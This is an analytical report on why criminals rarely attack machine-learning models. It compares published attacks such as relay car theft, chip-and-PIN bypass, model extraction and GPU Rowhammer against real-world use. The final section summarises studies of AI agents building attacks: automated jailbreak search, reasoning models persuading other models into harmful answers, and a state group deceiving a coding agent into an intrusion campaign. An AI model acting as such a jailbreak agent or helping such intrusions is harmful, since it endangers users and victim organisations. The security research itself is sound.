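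If each success gains the attacker 200 and each target costs him 50, the attack can be profitable only if it works more than 25% of the time. Published attacks hid signs from four production cars roughly 7% of the time. At that rate, he loses an average of 36 per target, so a bigger campaign loses more. At 50%, he recovers his fixed cost after 400 targets.

The strong attack may still be a poor choice. A phisher who emails a million people makes about 149,000. An attacker using the strong attack would need about 3,380 targets to make as much, which would take eleven months at ten a day. If he also has to stand near each target, and each attempt carries a 1% chance of an arrest that would cost him 5,000, the expected penalty is 50 per target, which is more than the roughly 44 he makes from each.

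Apruzzese and colleagues found that research papers on these attacks hardly ever give a cost in money. Without those figures, the formula can show which obstacles matter but can't predict a particular crime.

### Finding victims and getting paid

Herley (2014) argued in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that attackers cannot try every possible attack on every user. About two billion people were online at the time, so even two million attackers would have had a thousand users each. Most users ignored much of the security advice they were given and still escaped regular harm. Security textbooks nevertheless often assume that a defender must block every possible attack, because a determined attacker will try them all.

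Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds little to the cost. Spam and phishing are scalable, but most kinds of attack are not, because they take some work or travel for each victim. The laser attacks on speakers and robotaxis are not scalable, since someone has to set up the device and aim it at each target. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), which Herley co-wrote, gives the example of a customer's dog. Knowing the dog's name may occasionally let an attacker into the customer's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

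An attacker who works on victims one at a time has to pick profitable ones, and he can't see in advance who they are. Suppose that one home in 10,000 has a smart speaker that controls a lock, sits in view of a place where a stranger could set up a laser, and guards something worth stealing. If a burglar needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, he has to find outward signs that are about 500 times as common among those homes as among others:

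(1/20) / (1/10,000) = 500

Herley compares this task with medical screening. A positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, and doctors reached that figure after decades of work with millions of cases.

The attacker must then turn access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief needs "money mules", people who receive the stolen funds and send them on in a form the bank can't recall. Herley thought the supply of mules limited this business more than the supply of stolen passwords did. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

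This part of the argument is dated. Herley mentioned ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, only as a possible strategy. It has since become a major criminal business, and victims can pay in cryptocurrency, so no bank can reverse the payment. But the easier it is to make money from ransomware, the less reason criminals have to attack models instead. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) points out that hospitals may use machine learning to detect payment fraud, yet criminals mostly attack hospitals with ransomware.

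Raff and colleagues add that an attacker with enough access for a white-box attack usually has an easier option. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital scan to deceive a diagnostic model could probably change the patient's written record instead.

### The defender's calculation

Attackers are not being kept away by robust models, because few companies build them. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to the task. They also work out when a robust model is worth having. If an attack costs a company the same as an ordinary error, the break-even point is

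z = A × p

where A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is now the share of all predictions that are attacks, and z is the accuracy that the robust model gives up. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the company should accept a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points, even before it pays for the extra training.

The result depends heavily on assuming equal costs. If each successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the same equations give an acceptable loss of about 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues concede that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan abroad. Their advice that most companies do without robust models therefore suits the maker of a photo-sorting app much better than a bank.

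### Most known software flaws go unused

Several organisations record both software flaws and their use by attackers, so data on conventional hacking can help test whether working attacks often go unused. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that attackers have used only about 6% of all published flaws. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, cites a study that puts the figure at 5%.

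The share is lower for recent flaws. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks attacks, found that by the end of 2025 attackers had used 1% of the flaws published that year. CyberScoop gives the count as 422 out of more than 40,000. Google's threat researchers put the share at 0.23% for flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The difference is partly because attackers have had less time to use recent flaws. In Cyentia's data, half of the flaws that attackers eventually use are first attacked more than about four and a half months after publication.

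Ready-made code does not guarantee an attack either. VulnCheck counted more than 14,000 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, for over 10,000 of the flaws published in 2025. Even if those flaws include all 422 that attackers used, that is only about 4%. The share must be higher for flaws with working exploits, because many AI-written exploits don't work or are fake.

By this standard, it isn't surprising that criminals have ignored most attacks on machine learning. The comparison is loose, since it sets research papers against software flaws. But it probably favours machine-learning attacks, because an exploit for a web server can work from anywhere on every unpatched copy, while a printed pattern may fail on another model of car.

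Criminals attack AI products mostly through ordinary flaws in the code around the model. Google's researchers tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, and could confirm attacks on only a handful. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a VulnCheck report (Garrity, 2026), counts 28 such flaws that attackers have used. Intruders who attacked Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, stole passwords and installed software that mines cryptocurrency. They wanted the computer and its credentials, and did not need to deceive a model. However, Google's researchers say that attackers can also use prompt injection, which does deceive the model, to reach the code-running parts of such tools.

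Conventional attacks may also be getting easier, which would give attackers less reason to target a learned model. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that the number of flaws attackers used rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Google's researchers think AI may be helping attackers turn published patches into working attacks.

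### The access that researchers assume

Attackers can weigh whether an attack is worthwhile only once they can reach the system. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compares the access that research papers assume with the access that outsiders have in practice. Its survey, conducted between April and July 2023, covered 271 people who work with AI in industry, of whom 201 answered every question.

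| Attack | What papers usually assume | Share of respondents who reported the necessary access |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | The attacker alters 10–30% of the training data (13 of 16 papers in one review) | 6.6% said outsiders could reach the training data |
| Backdoor | The attacker alters 10–30% of the training data (20 of 32 papers) | 4.7% said outsiders could reach both the training data and the finished model's input |
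| White-box evasion | The attacker knows the model and can submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | The attacker can make 100–1,000 queries (8 of 11 papers) | 34.6% allowed the attack in principle, but only 4.8% set a limit in this range |

White-box evasion and direct poisoning would therefore be impossible against most of these systems. The figures for poisoning understate the risk, because an attacker may be able to corrupt public data before a company collects it. About 18% of respondents took more than half their training data from public sources or didn't know how much. Nearly half fine-tuned models from someone else.

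In more than a third of cases, an outsider could submit inputs and see the results, which is the access black-box evasion needs, and 15.6% of respondents set no limit on queries. Lack of access can't explain why evasion with optimised inputs is so rare in these systems, so low profits and easier alternatives probably matter more.

The survey has important limits. Grosse and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and professional groups, mostly in Europe and North America, and relied on what people said about their own systems. They excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey provides little evidence about prompt injection. An attacker can also put a sign in front of a camera without an account or permission to submit a query, and this kind of access is hard to capture in a questionnaire.

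Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, a newer study of people's concerns and training. Five had come across security flaws in machine-learning projects. Eight had worked with neural networks, and five of those eight thought poisoning best described how someone would attack one, although few outsiders in the larger survey could reach the training data directly.

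Kakkad and colleagues conclude that people with a security background worry more about these attacks, while a background in machine learning makes no clear difference. The evidence is weak because it comes from 12 people and six statistical tests. After the usual correction for multiple tests, only the link with a background in privacy remains significant.

They also asked 15 students what they had learned from hacking contests. Nine had learned about attacks on websites and one about attacks on machine learning. The group is tiny, but if people who learn to hack are generally like these students, an attacker will find it easier to hire someone who can break into a website than someone who can optimise a patch.

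### Why researchers publish attacks that criminals ignore

A criminal needs a method that succeeds on average, while a researcher can publish a single surprising success achieved under favourable conditions. The researcher also never has to find a paying victim.

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 among papers from security conferences and journals and 1.12 to 1 among those from AI venues. Zhang thinks attacks are easier to publish because breaking one model is enough to show that an attack works, while reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attacks, including ones designed to defeat it. Companies also have little reason to publish the defences they use.

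The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends on which reviews Zhang chose. One of them, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and only 5 defence papers. Across all 16 reviews, counting duplicates, the ratio is 1.40 to 1, but it falls to 1.10 to 1 without that review. Of the 16 reviews, 11 cite more attacks than defences, so the imbalance does not come entirely from that one review.

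Zhang considers the objection that a young field should study attacks first, because nobody can defend against a threat they don't understand. This is reasonable for new products such as AI agents, but less convincing for image recognition, where researchers have studied attacks for more than a decade. The incentives mean that the number of published attacks is poor evidence of how many criminals would want to use them, and that some products may be better protected than the literature suggests.

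### How attacks could go unrecorded

The lack of known cases may partly reflect poor records. Even for ordinary software flaws, organisations that look for attacks disagree about how many flaws attackers are using. Google's researchers recorded 141 in the first eight months of 2026, while Garrity lists 495 in the first six. They may count differently, but Garrity's monthly rate is nearly five times Google's, which suggests that the number depends a great deal on who is looking. VulnCheck also runs decoys, which are real vulnerable computers left online for attackers to find. It saw attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws on these decoys, and only 12 of the 61 were on the US government's list of flaws known to be in use.

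Decoys would be much harder to set up for attacks on cars or face checks, so defenders have to rely on victims to notice these attacks. Grosse and colleagues tried to find out how likely companies were to detect an attack on their models, but the answers clustered so evenly around 50 on a scale of 1 to 100 that the researchers couldn't use them. Many respondents may have been guessing.

A company that notices an attack can often keep it quiet. ITPro reports that large cloud providers routinely fix flaws in their own services without requesting an entry in the public catalogue. The provider of an online model could likewise retrain it after an attack, and outsiders would have no record of the attack or the repair.

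Reporting rules help only in part, because most apply to a particular kind of harm, whatever its cause. In the EU, companies must normally tell a data-protection authority about a breach of personal data within 72 hours of learning of it. That could cover a calendar stolen through prompt injection, but not a missed stop sign. US rules require reports of certain crashes involving automated driving, so a car that drives past a stickered stop sign without hitting anything would not be reported. Even after a crash, an investigator might not think to examine the sign. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, but to the authorities rather than the public.

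Public collections have other gaps. The maturity labels in MITRE ATLAS show whether a real attacker has used a technique, but not how often. The catalogue's case studies also include tests. Raff and colleagues took cases from the catalogue, dropped those that lacked independent details or in which no one had used an algorithm, and added some well-known research. Of the eight cases they examined, six were academic demonstrations or flaws reported to the maker. Another was Google's 2011 complaint that Microsoft's Bing was copying its search results, which Microsoft disputed. The only clear crime was the Shanghai tax fraud. These eight cases are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of the catalogue's cases are tests.

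The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, largely from news reports. It is useful for finding examples of deepfake fraud, because victims complain and cases go to trial. It is much less likely to include an attack that looked like a malfunction. It includes both accidents and deliberate misuse, so the total number of incidents does not measure the number of attacks on models.

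Even so, the lack of known cases is some evidence that attacks are rare. Suppose that each real attack has a 1% chance of becoming a well-documented public case, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay out of the public record is then

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% for 100 attacks

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% for 300 attacks

On these assumptions, dozens of attacks could easily have gone unrecorded, but almost certainly not thousands. Herley's argument supports this, since an attack that reaches millions of people is hard to hide. Any unrecorded cases are therefore more likely to be isolated attacks on chosen targets than part of a large criminal business.

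### Attackers who do not need a profit

Herley limits his analysis to attackers who want money. A state may care about a single target and can absorb the cost of preparation, and foreign police often cannot reach its hackers. Suppose that disabling one installation is worth 10 million to a state, and that a method costs 500,000 and works 10% of the time. The expected gain is 1 million, twice the cost, so the attempt is worthwhile even though it will probably fail.

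States still compare methods by cost and chance of success. If using a stolen password would cost 50,000 and have a 50% chance of achieving the same result, the state should try it first, which fits what the intruders did in Ukraine and Poland. A learned model becomes worth attacking when simpler routes are closed or would reveal the operation too early. Raff and colleagues advise governments and their suppliers to take such attacks more seriously than most companies need to. They give the same advice to banks, because of the high rewards, and to companies whose models end up in other firms' products. The public record is least reliable for states, which have good reasons to hide what they can do.

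Saboteurs and protesters don't need a profit, but they usually have simpler options. An attack that looks like a malfunction does little for someone who wants attention, and a person who only wants to stop a robotaxi can put a traffic cone on its hood.

The difficulty of finding a profitable victim doesn't deter a stalker or jealous former partner, who already knows the victim's address, daily routine and devices. Such an attacker may be willing to spend weeks on one person for no money. They probably lack the skill to build a laser device, but they could write a calendar invitation containing a hidden instruction.

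## Laboratory attacks that later reached real use

The figures in that calculation can change after researchers publish an attack. Someone may start selling ready-made equipment, or a new defence may block criminals' existing method. There are few examples in machine learning so far, but car thieves and card fraudsters have used attacks that researchers demonstrated years or months earlier. Other attacks have been public for about a decade without any known criminal use.

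### Making a car key seem closer

A keyless car unlocks when the owner pulls the door handle with the key in a pocket. The car sends a radio signal that normally reaches only a metre or two, and it unlocks if the right key responds. In a relay attack, one thief holds a device beside the car and another holds a second device near the key, often just outside the owner's house. The devices pass the car's signal to the key, which responds as usual. The key's response needs no relay because it can travel up to 100 metres.

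In *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars* (2011), Francillon, Danev and Capkun demonstrated relay attacks on ten keyless systems from eight manufacturers. They opened and started cars with the key up to 50 metres away, using devices that passed radio messages between the car and the key. The equipment cost between $100 and $1,000. Encryption did not prevent the attack, because the devices relayed genuine messages without having to read them. A car could detect the relay by timing the key's reply. A radio signal takes about 13 nanoseconds to reach a key 2 metres away and return, but 333 nanoseconds if the key is 50 metres away.

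By December 2016 a relay unit was on sale. The National Insurance Crime Bureau, a US non-profit, bought one from an overseas company through a security expert. According to Claims Journal (2016), engineers had developed it so that manufacturers could test their own cars. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Crime Watchdog Reveals Mystery Device Used by Vehicle Thieves* (2016) reports that the bureau tried it on 35 models, opened 19 and drove 18 away. The bureau had heard of the device being used in Europe, but the Los Angeles Times' *A ‘mystery device’ is letting thieves break into cars and drive off* (2016) called the threat in the United States "mostly theoretical" because police there had no report of a car stolen this way.

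In September 2017 thieves in Solihull, England, stole a Mercedes in one minute. Police believed it was the first relay theft caught on camera, according to the BBC's *Mercedes 'relay' box thieves caught on CCTV in Solihull*. The method soon became routine. In England and Wales, thieves manipulated the signal of a remote lock in 36% of vehicle thefts in 2019–20, according to a Home Office factsheet, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), and in 40% in 2022–23, according to The Independent. These figures may include jamming as well as relaying, so they don't show how many thieves used a relay.

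Since 2011, manufacturers had made the older ways of stealing a car much harder. Richard Billyeald of Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-security body, says in Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last* that casual theft and joyriding have all but disappeared, and that well-funded gangs have replaced the amateurs. The gangs could also buy the technology. The BBC's *Keyless car theft devices used by criminals sell for £20k online* found theft gadgets on sale for up to €25,000, at least twenty times what the researchers had spent. Buyers presumably pay that much because the gadgets require no knowledge of radio engineering. Gangs also rent them to one another for large sums.

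The Crime and Policing Act 2026 made it an offence in Britain to possess such a device without a legitimate purpose. NVCRP's *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft* lists approved security testing as a legitimate purpose, so the use engineers built the 2016 unit for should remain legal. Experts told the BBC that the ban was unlikely to stop the gangs.

### Forty cards with two chips

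The second attack took much less time to reach criminals. When a customer types a PIN into a shop's card terminal, the terminal often passes it to the chip on the card, which replies whether it is correct. Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues reported in *Chip and PIN is Broken* (2010) that nothing proved this reply came from the chip. They placed a device between the card and the terminal, and it answered "correct" to any PIN without passing it to the card. The terminal recorded a successful PIN check, while the card behaved as if the terminal had not asked for one. The bank received evidence of both but did not notice the contradiction.

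The parts included a $189 circuit board, a $2 interface chip and an $8 card reader, all connected to a laptop. Some critics called the attack theoretical because the equipment was bulky, although the researchers had used it at three real shops. Steven Murdoch and colleagues replied that criminals could shrink it, and described a version that would fit inside a card, using a chip cut from a stolen one. Saar Drimer told Silicon UK (*Chip And PIN Is 'Broken', Researchers Claim*) that one criminal could build a kit for others who did not understand how it worked. Murdoch recalled in *Just how sophisticated will card fraud techniques become?* (Bentham's Gaze, 2015) that the UK Cards Association, the banks' trade body, had said the method would "never present a real threat to our customers' cards".

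In May 2011, about fifteen months after the researchers went public, French bankers noticed that someone in Belgium was using a dozen cards stolen in France. *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results* (Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues, 2015) describes the forensic investigation. X-rays showed that each forged card contained a chip from a stolen card wired to a second chip. Measurements of the card's power consumption showed that the second chip passed ordinary commands on to the stolen one but answered the PIN check itself.

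The gang made about 7,000 purchases with 40 cards and took just under €600,000, according to Ferradi's slides. The extra chip made the cards up to 0.7 millimetres thicker, but they still fitted into shop terminals. The gang used the cards repeatedly at the same few places, and police arrested its members in 2011 and 2012, according to Help Net Security's *Criminals hacked chip-and-PIN system by perfecting researchers’ PoC attack*.

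The forensic paper's title implies that the gang got the idea from the researchers. This is likely, given the timing and how closely the forgeries match the predicted design. But Murdoch and colleagues had already heard from customers whose banks insisted that a thief must have known their PIN, and they thought this attack might explain some of those cases, which would mean criminals discovered it first.

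### Text messages sent to the wrong phone

Telephone companies use a set of messages called Signalling System 7 (SS7) to tell one another where a customer's phone is and where to deliver calls and texts. Engineers designed it when a few large companies ran all the networks and trusted one another, so networks generally accepted these messages without checking whether the sender had a right to send them. In 2008 the German researcher Tobias Engel showed that SS7 could reveal a phone's location. In December 2014 he and another German researcher, Karsten Nohl, showed separately at a hacker congress in Hamburg that an outsider with access to SS7 could intercept calls and texts.

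Thieves used this attack against bank customers in Germany in January 2017, a little over two years after the talks. In May the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported, with confirmation from the operator O2-Telefónica, that the thieves had first stolen customers' online banking passwords. They then used a foreign network's access to SS7 to redirect the banks' text messages containing codes for approving transfers. In 2019 Metro Bank in Britain confirmed that a small number of its customers had been hit by a similar attack.

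Thieves had no need to divert text messages while a stolen password was enough to empty a bank account. That changed when banks began requiring a texted code as well, but thieves could get the code more easily by persuading a phone company's staff to move the victim's number to a new SIM card. This is probably one reason why SS7 theft never became as common as relay theft.

### Copying a model through its answers

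Model extraction has made a similar move within machine learning. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied models that companies offered as paid online services. Their simplest target, logistic regression, turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability p. Anyone who receives p can undo the last step:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

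The customer chooses the inputs x, so each answer gives one equation for the unknown weights w and the constant b. With n weights, n + 1 well-chosen queries are enough. If a model with two inputs returns 50% for (0, 0), 73% for (1, 0) and 27% for (0, 1), the left side of the equation is about 0, 1 and −1, so b is 0 and the weights are 1 and −1. The team copied a digit-reading model on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

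Nobody can solve for the billions of weights in a large language model this way. A competitor can instead collect the model's answers to many questions and train another model to imitate them, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, about as many as Tramèr and colleagues needed for the whole digit model.

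The US government made the same accusation on 8 September 2026, when three security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies called the copying "industrial-scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Companies do routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the dispute is about using another company's model to build a competitor, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict. Distillation is not illegal in itself, so this attack has moved into commercial use rather than crime.

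An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones, but two people who know the Chinese developers said it was one of several causes. Outsiders can't settle this, because they would have to train the same models again without the copied answers. Both the American companies and their Chinese competitors have an interest in the answer. The accusation suggests that several companies found copying worthwhile, but it doesn't show that they would have fallen far behind without it.

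The link between the 2016 paper and these companies is also less direct than in the case of the chip cards. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean had described distillation in 2015 as a way to make models smaller, and an engineer could have thought to try it on a rival's model without ever reading a paper on model theft.

### Memory faults that criminals leave alone

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. In 2014 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that reading the same rows of memory many thousands of times in a fraction of a second can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. The attack is called Rowhammer. Researchers have since used it to steal encryption keys and take control of Android phones, but Sims writes in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that there are no reports of its use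 in the wild.

In 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar at the University of Toronto extended the Rowhammer attack to graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. In *GPUHammer*, they flipped only eight bits in the memory of an Nvidia card, but one well-placed flip reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. A single flip can do this much damage because, in a common 16-bit format for storing a model's weights, changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and swamps everything added to it.

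Three teams went further in April 2026, as Хакер's *Новые Rowhammer-атаки работают против машин с видеокартами Nvidia* (2026) reports:

| Attack | Result | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | 129 flips per memory bank on an RTX 6000, 64 times as many as in 2025; access to the whole computer's memory | A hardware protection called the IOMMU switched off |
| GeForge | 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000; full control of the computer | The IOMMU switched off |
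| GPUBreach | Full control of a computer with an RTX A6000, a card widely used to train AI | Flaws in Nvidia's driver; works with the IOMMU on |

The attacks in the first two rows require the IOMMU to be off, but this is weak protection because most computers leave it off by default. Nvidia had advised customers to switch on error correction, which repairs some flipped bits but reduces the card's speed by about 10%. Sims reports that error correction only slows the newer attacks. Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, describes another attack, GPUThor, as a challenge to Nvidia's advice.

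All these attacks require the attacker to be running a program on the victim's machine already. That is realistic where strangers rent parts of the same server, but an attacker who has got that far can usually look for an ordinary software flaw that gives the same control. Google paid the Toronto team $600 for reporting GPUBreach, far less than the €25,000 price of a car thief's gadget, though a bounty isn't a market price.

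In October 2026 Eclypsium, a hardware-security company, changed the weights of a running model by writing directly to a server's memory, without using Rowhammer. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, which carries CNN's story, reports that the altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. In another test it gave a far higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The change took less than a minute, and the user would have noticed nothing.

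The attacker first needs access to one of the small management computers inside a data centre, and the operator must have disabled certain protections. Nvidia called the scenarios hypothetical and said that strong memory protection blocks them. Two outside experts whom CNN consulted found the results credible. Eclypsium thinks states could use the attack against a chosen user, which would be a stronger motive than exists for most attacks on models. Eclypsium demonstrated the attack on its own test platform, and the story mentions no real victim.

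Spectre is another famous attack with no well-documented public case of malicious use. Researchers disclosed it in January 2018. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and carrying them out early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the discarded work has already changed which data is in its fast memory. Another program can work out secrets by timing its own access to that memory. Google's researchers read protected memory at about 1,500 bytes a second. At that speed, reading 16 gigabytes would take about 123 days, so an attacker has to know where the secret is.

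Researchers still find new variants of Spectre. In September 2025 a team at ETH Zurich presented VMScape, which let someone renting a virtual machine read data from the software hosting it. The closest known case to real use came in 2021, when the security researcher Julien Voisin found working Spectre programs on VirusTotal. They appear to have come from a commercial toolkit for authorised security tests. Spectre and Rowhammer leave few traces, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that criminals don't use them than it would be for car theft.

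### Five conditions against seven cases

Five conditions could plausibly explain why some of these attacks reached real use and others did not. The table applies them to each case.

| Attack | Packaged tool | Direct route to money or power | Many identical targets | Easier route closed | Low risk of being caught | Known real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay theft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
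| PIN bypass | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| SS7 interception | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Model extraction | Not needed | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Alleged by US agencies and companies |
| Rowhammer | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | None |
| Spectre | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Tampering with AI servers | No | For a state | Yes | No | Probably | None, but published only in October 2026 |

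A packaged tool probably affects how many people use an attack more than whether anyone does. One clearly helped car thieves, but the card gang managed without one, and companies that copy a model need only an account. Spectre did not spread even though it had a packaged tool.

Relay theft gives the thief a car and the PIN attack gives the fraudster goods, so both lead directly to money. Rowhammer and Spectre give the attacker control of a computer or a secret, which the attacker must then turn into something else. This difference can't fully explain which attacks reach real use, because criminals often use ordinary software flaws to gain the same control or secrets. People also use attacks that bring them neither money nor power, such as prompt injections planted as pranks.

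The number of targets is a poor guide to which attacks reach real use. Spectre affected most of the world's modern processors, while distillation needs only one model worth copying, because a single success captures much of that model's value. Rowhammer is a partial exception, since the weak cells differ between memory chips and the attacker has to search each chip for useful bit flips.

Low risk to the attacker is an even weaker predictor of real use. Police in England and Wales identified no suspect in more than 92,000 of almost 122,000 car thefts (about 76%) in the year to March 2025, according to Auto Express, which makes relay theft attractive. But the card fraudsters had to stand in front of shop staff, and they ended up in jail or at least in court after using the same shops too often, while Spectre would expose its user to hardly any risk. The condition is also biased, because an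 attack that nobody can detect will never be counted as known use.

The explanation that fits these cases best is that an easier route was closed. Immobilisers stopped thieves from starting a car without its key, the PIN stopped them from forging a signature, and bank codes meant a stolen password was no longer enough. By contrast, someone who could use Rowhammer usually still has simpler options. The fit is imperfect, because SS7 thieves could have hijacked a victim's phone number instead, and Chinese companies could train on their own data or use openly available models, though perhaps with worse results. A weaker explanation covers these cases too, namely that the attack only has to be the easiest way for a particular attacker to get what they want.

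Seven cases are too few to prove this. Suppose that a condition has nothing to do with real use and fits each case by the toss of a coin. Leaving out the attack on AI servers, which is too recent to judge, it would match all six remaining outcomes with a probability of 1 in 64. With five such conditions, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is

1 − (63/64)⁵ ≈ 8%

In practice the chance is higher, because whoever fills in the table already knows which attacks criminals adopted, and several entries are a matter of judgment.

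### What AI agents add

AI agents could change the first condition by doing the work of a packaged tool for any attack described in a published paper. The best early test was *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether agents could break published defences against adversarial examples. The agent had to read the paper and its code, then construct an attack on its own. One agent broke 75% of the defences that resembled teaching exercises, with tidy code, but only 13% of those that researchers had released. Another agent, built on a stronger model, broke 21% of the released defences. Most of the difficulty seems to have come from messy code rather than the mathematics, and models have since improved most at coding.

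Agents have also invented attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, improve the algorithms that search for text to make a language model misbehave. It started from existing algorithms, tested its changes and kept what worked. The resulting algorithms beat more than 30 published methods. On one open model trained to resist prompt injection, their attacks succeeded every time, compared with 56% for the best older method, even though the agent had developed the algorithms on other models. The attacks are still white-box, because the search requires the target model's weights.

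Some attacks now need hardly any skill. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four models a short instruction to persuade other models to answer harmful requests, then let them work on their own. For 97% of the requests, at least one pairing of attacker and target succeeded. But the most resistant target, Claude 4 Sonnet, fully complied with fewer than 3%, so the 97% figure reflects the weakest targets more than the typical one.

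People still did better than automated attacks in one direct comparison. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with automated methods, and also ran a contest for human attackers. The automated methods got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, while the human contestants defeated every defence they faced. The comparison may turn out differently with newer models.

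All these studies worked on models, mostly language models, in a test environment. An agent could also do much of an attacker's work in older attacks. The researchers who tested stickers on four cars needed help from the inventors of three unreleased attacks to rebuild them, which an agent might now do from the papers alone. Eclypsium's attack on AI servers also takes technical knowledge, which CNN reports many agents can supply. But an agent can't drive past a sign to check whether a particular car misses it, or give an outsider access to a data centre's management network.

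Agents also make ordinary break-ins easier, so the best-fitting condition is harder to meet. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, with the agent doing 80% to 90% of the work. The group used it to look for weak points, write exploits and collect passwords. The group did deceive Claude by saying that the work was legitimate security testing, but only to get help breaking into conventional computers.
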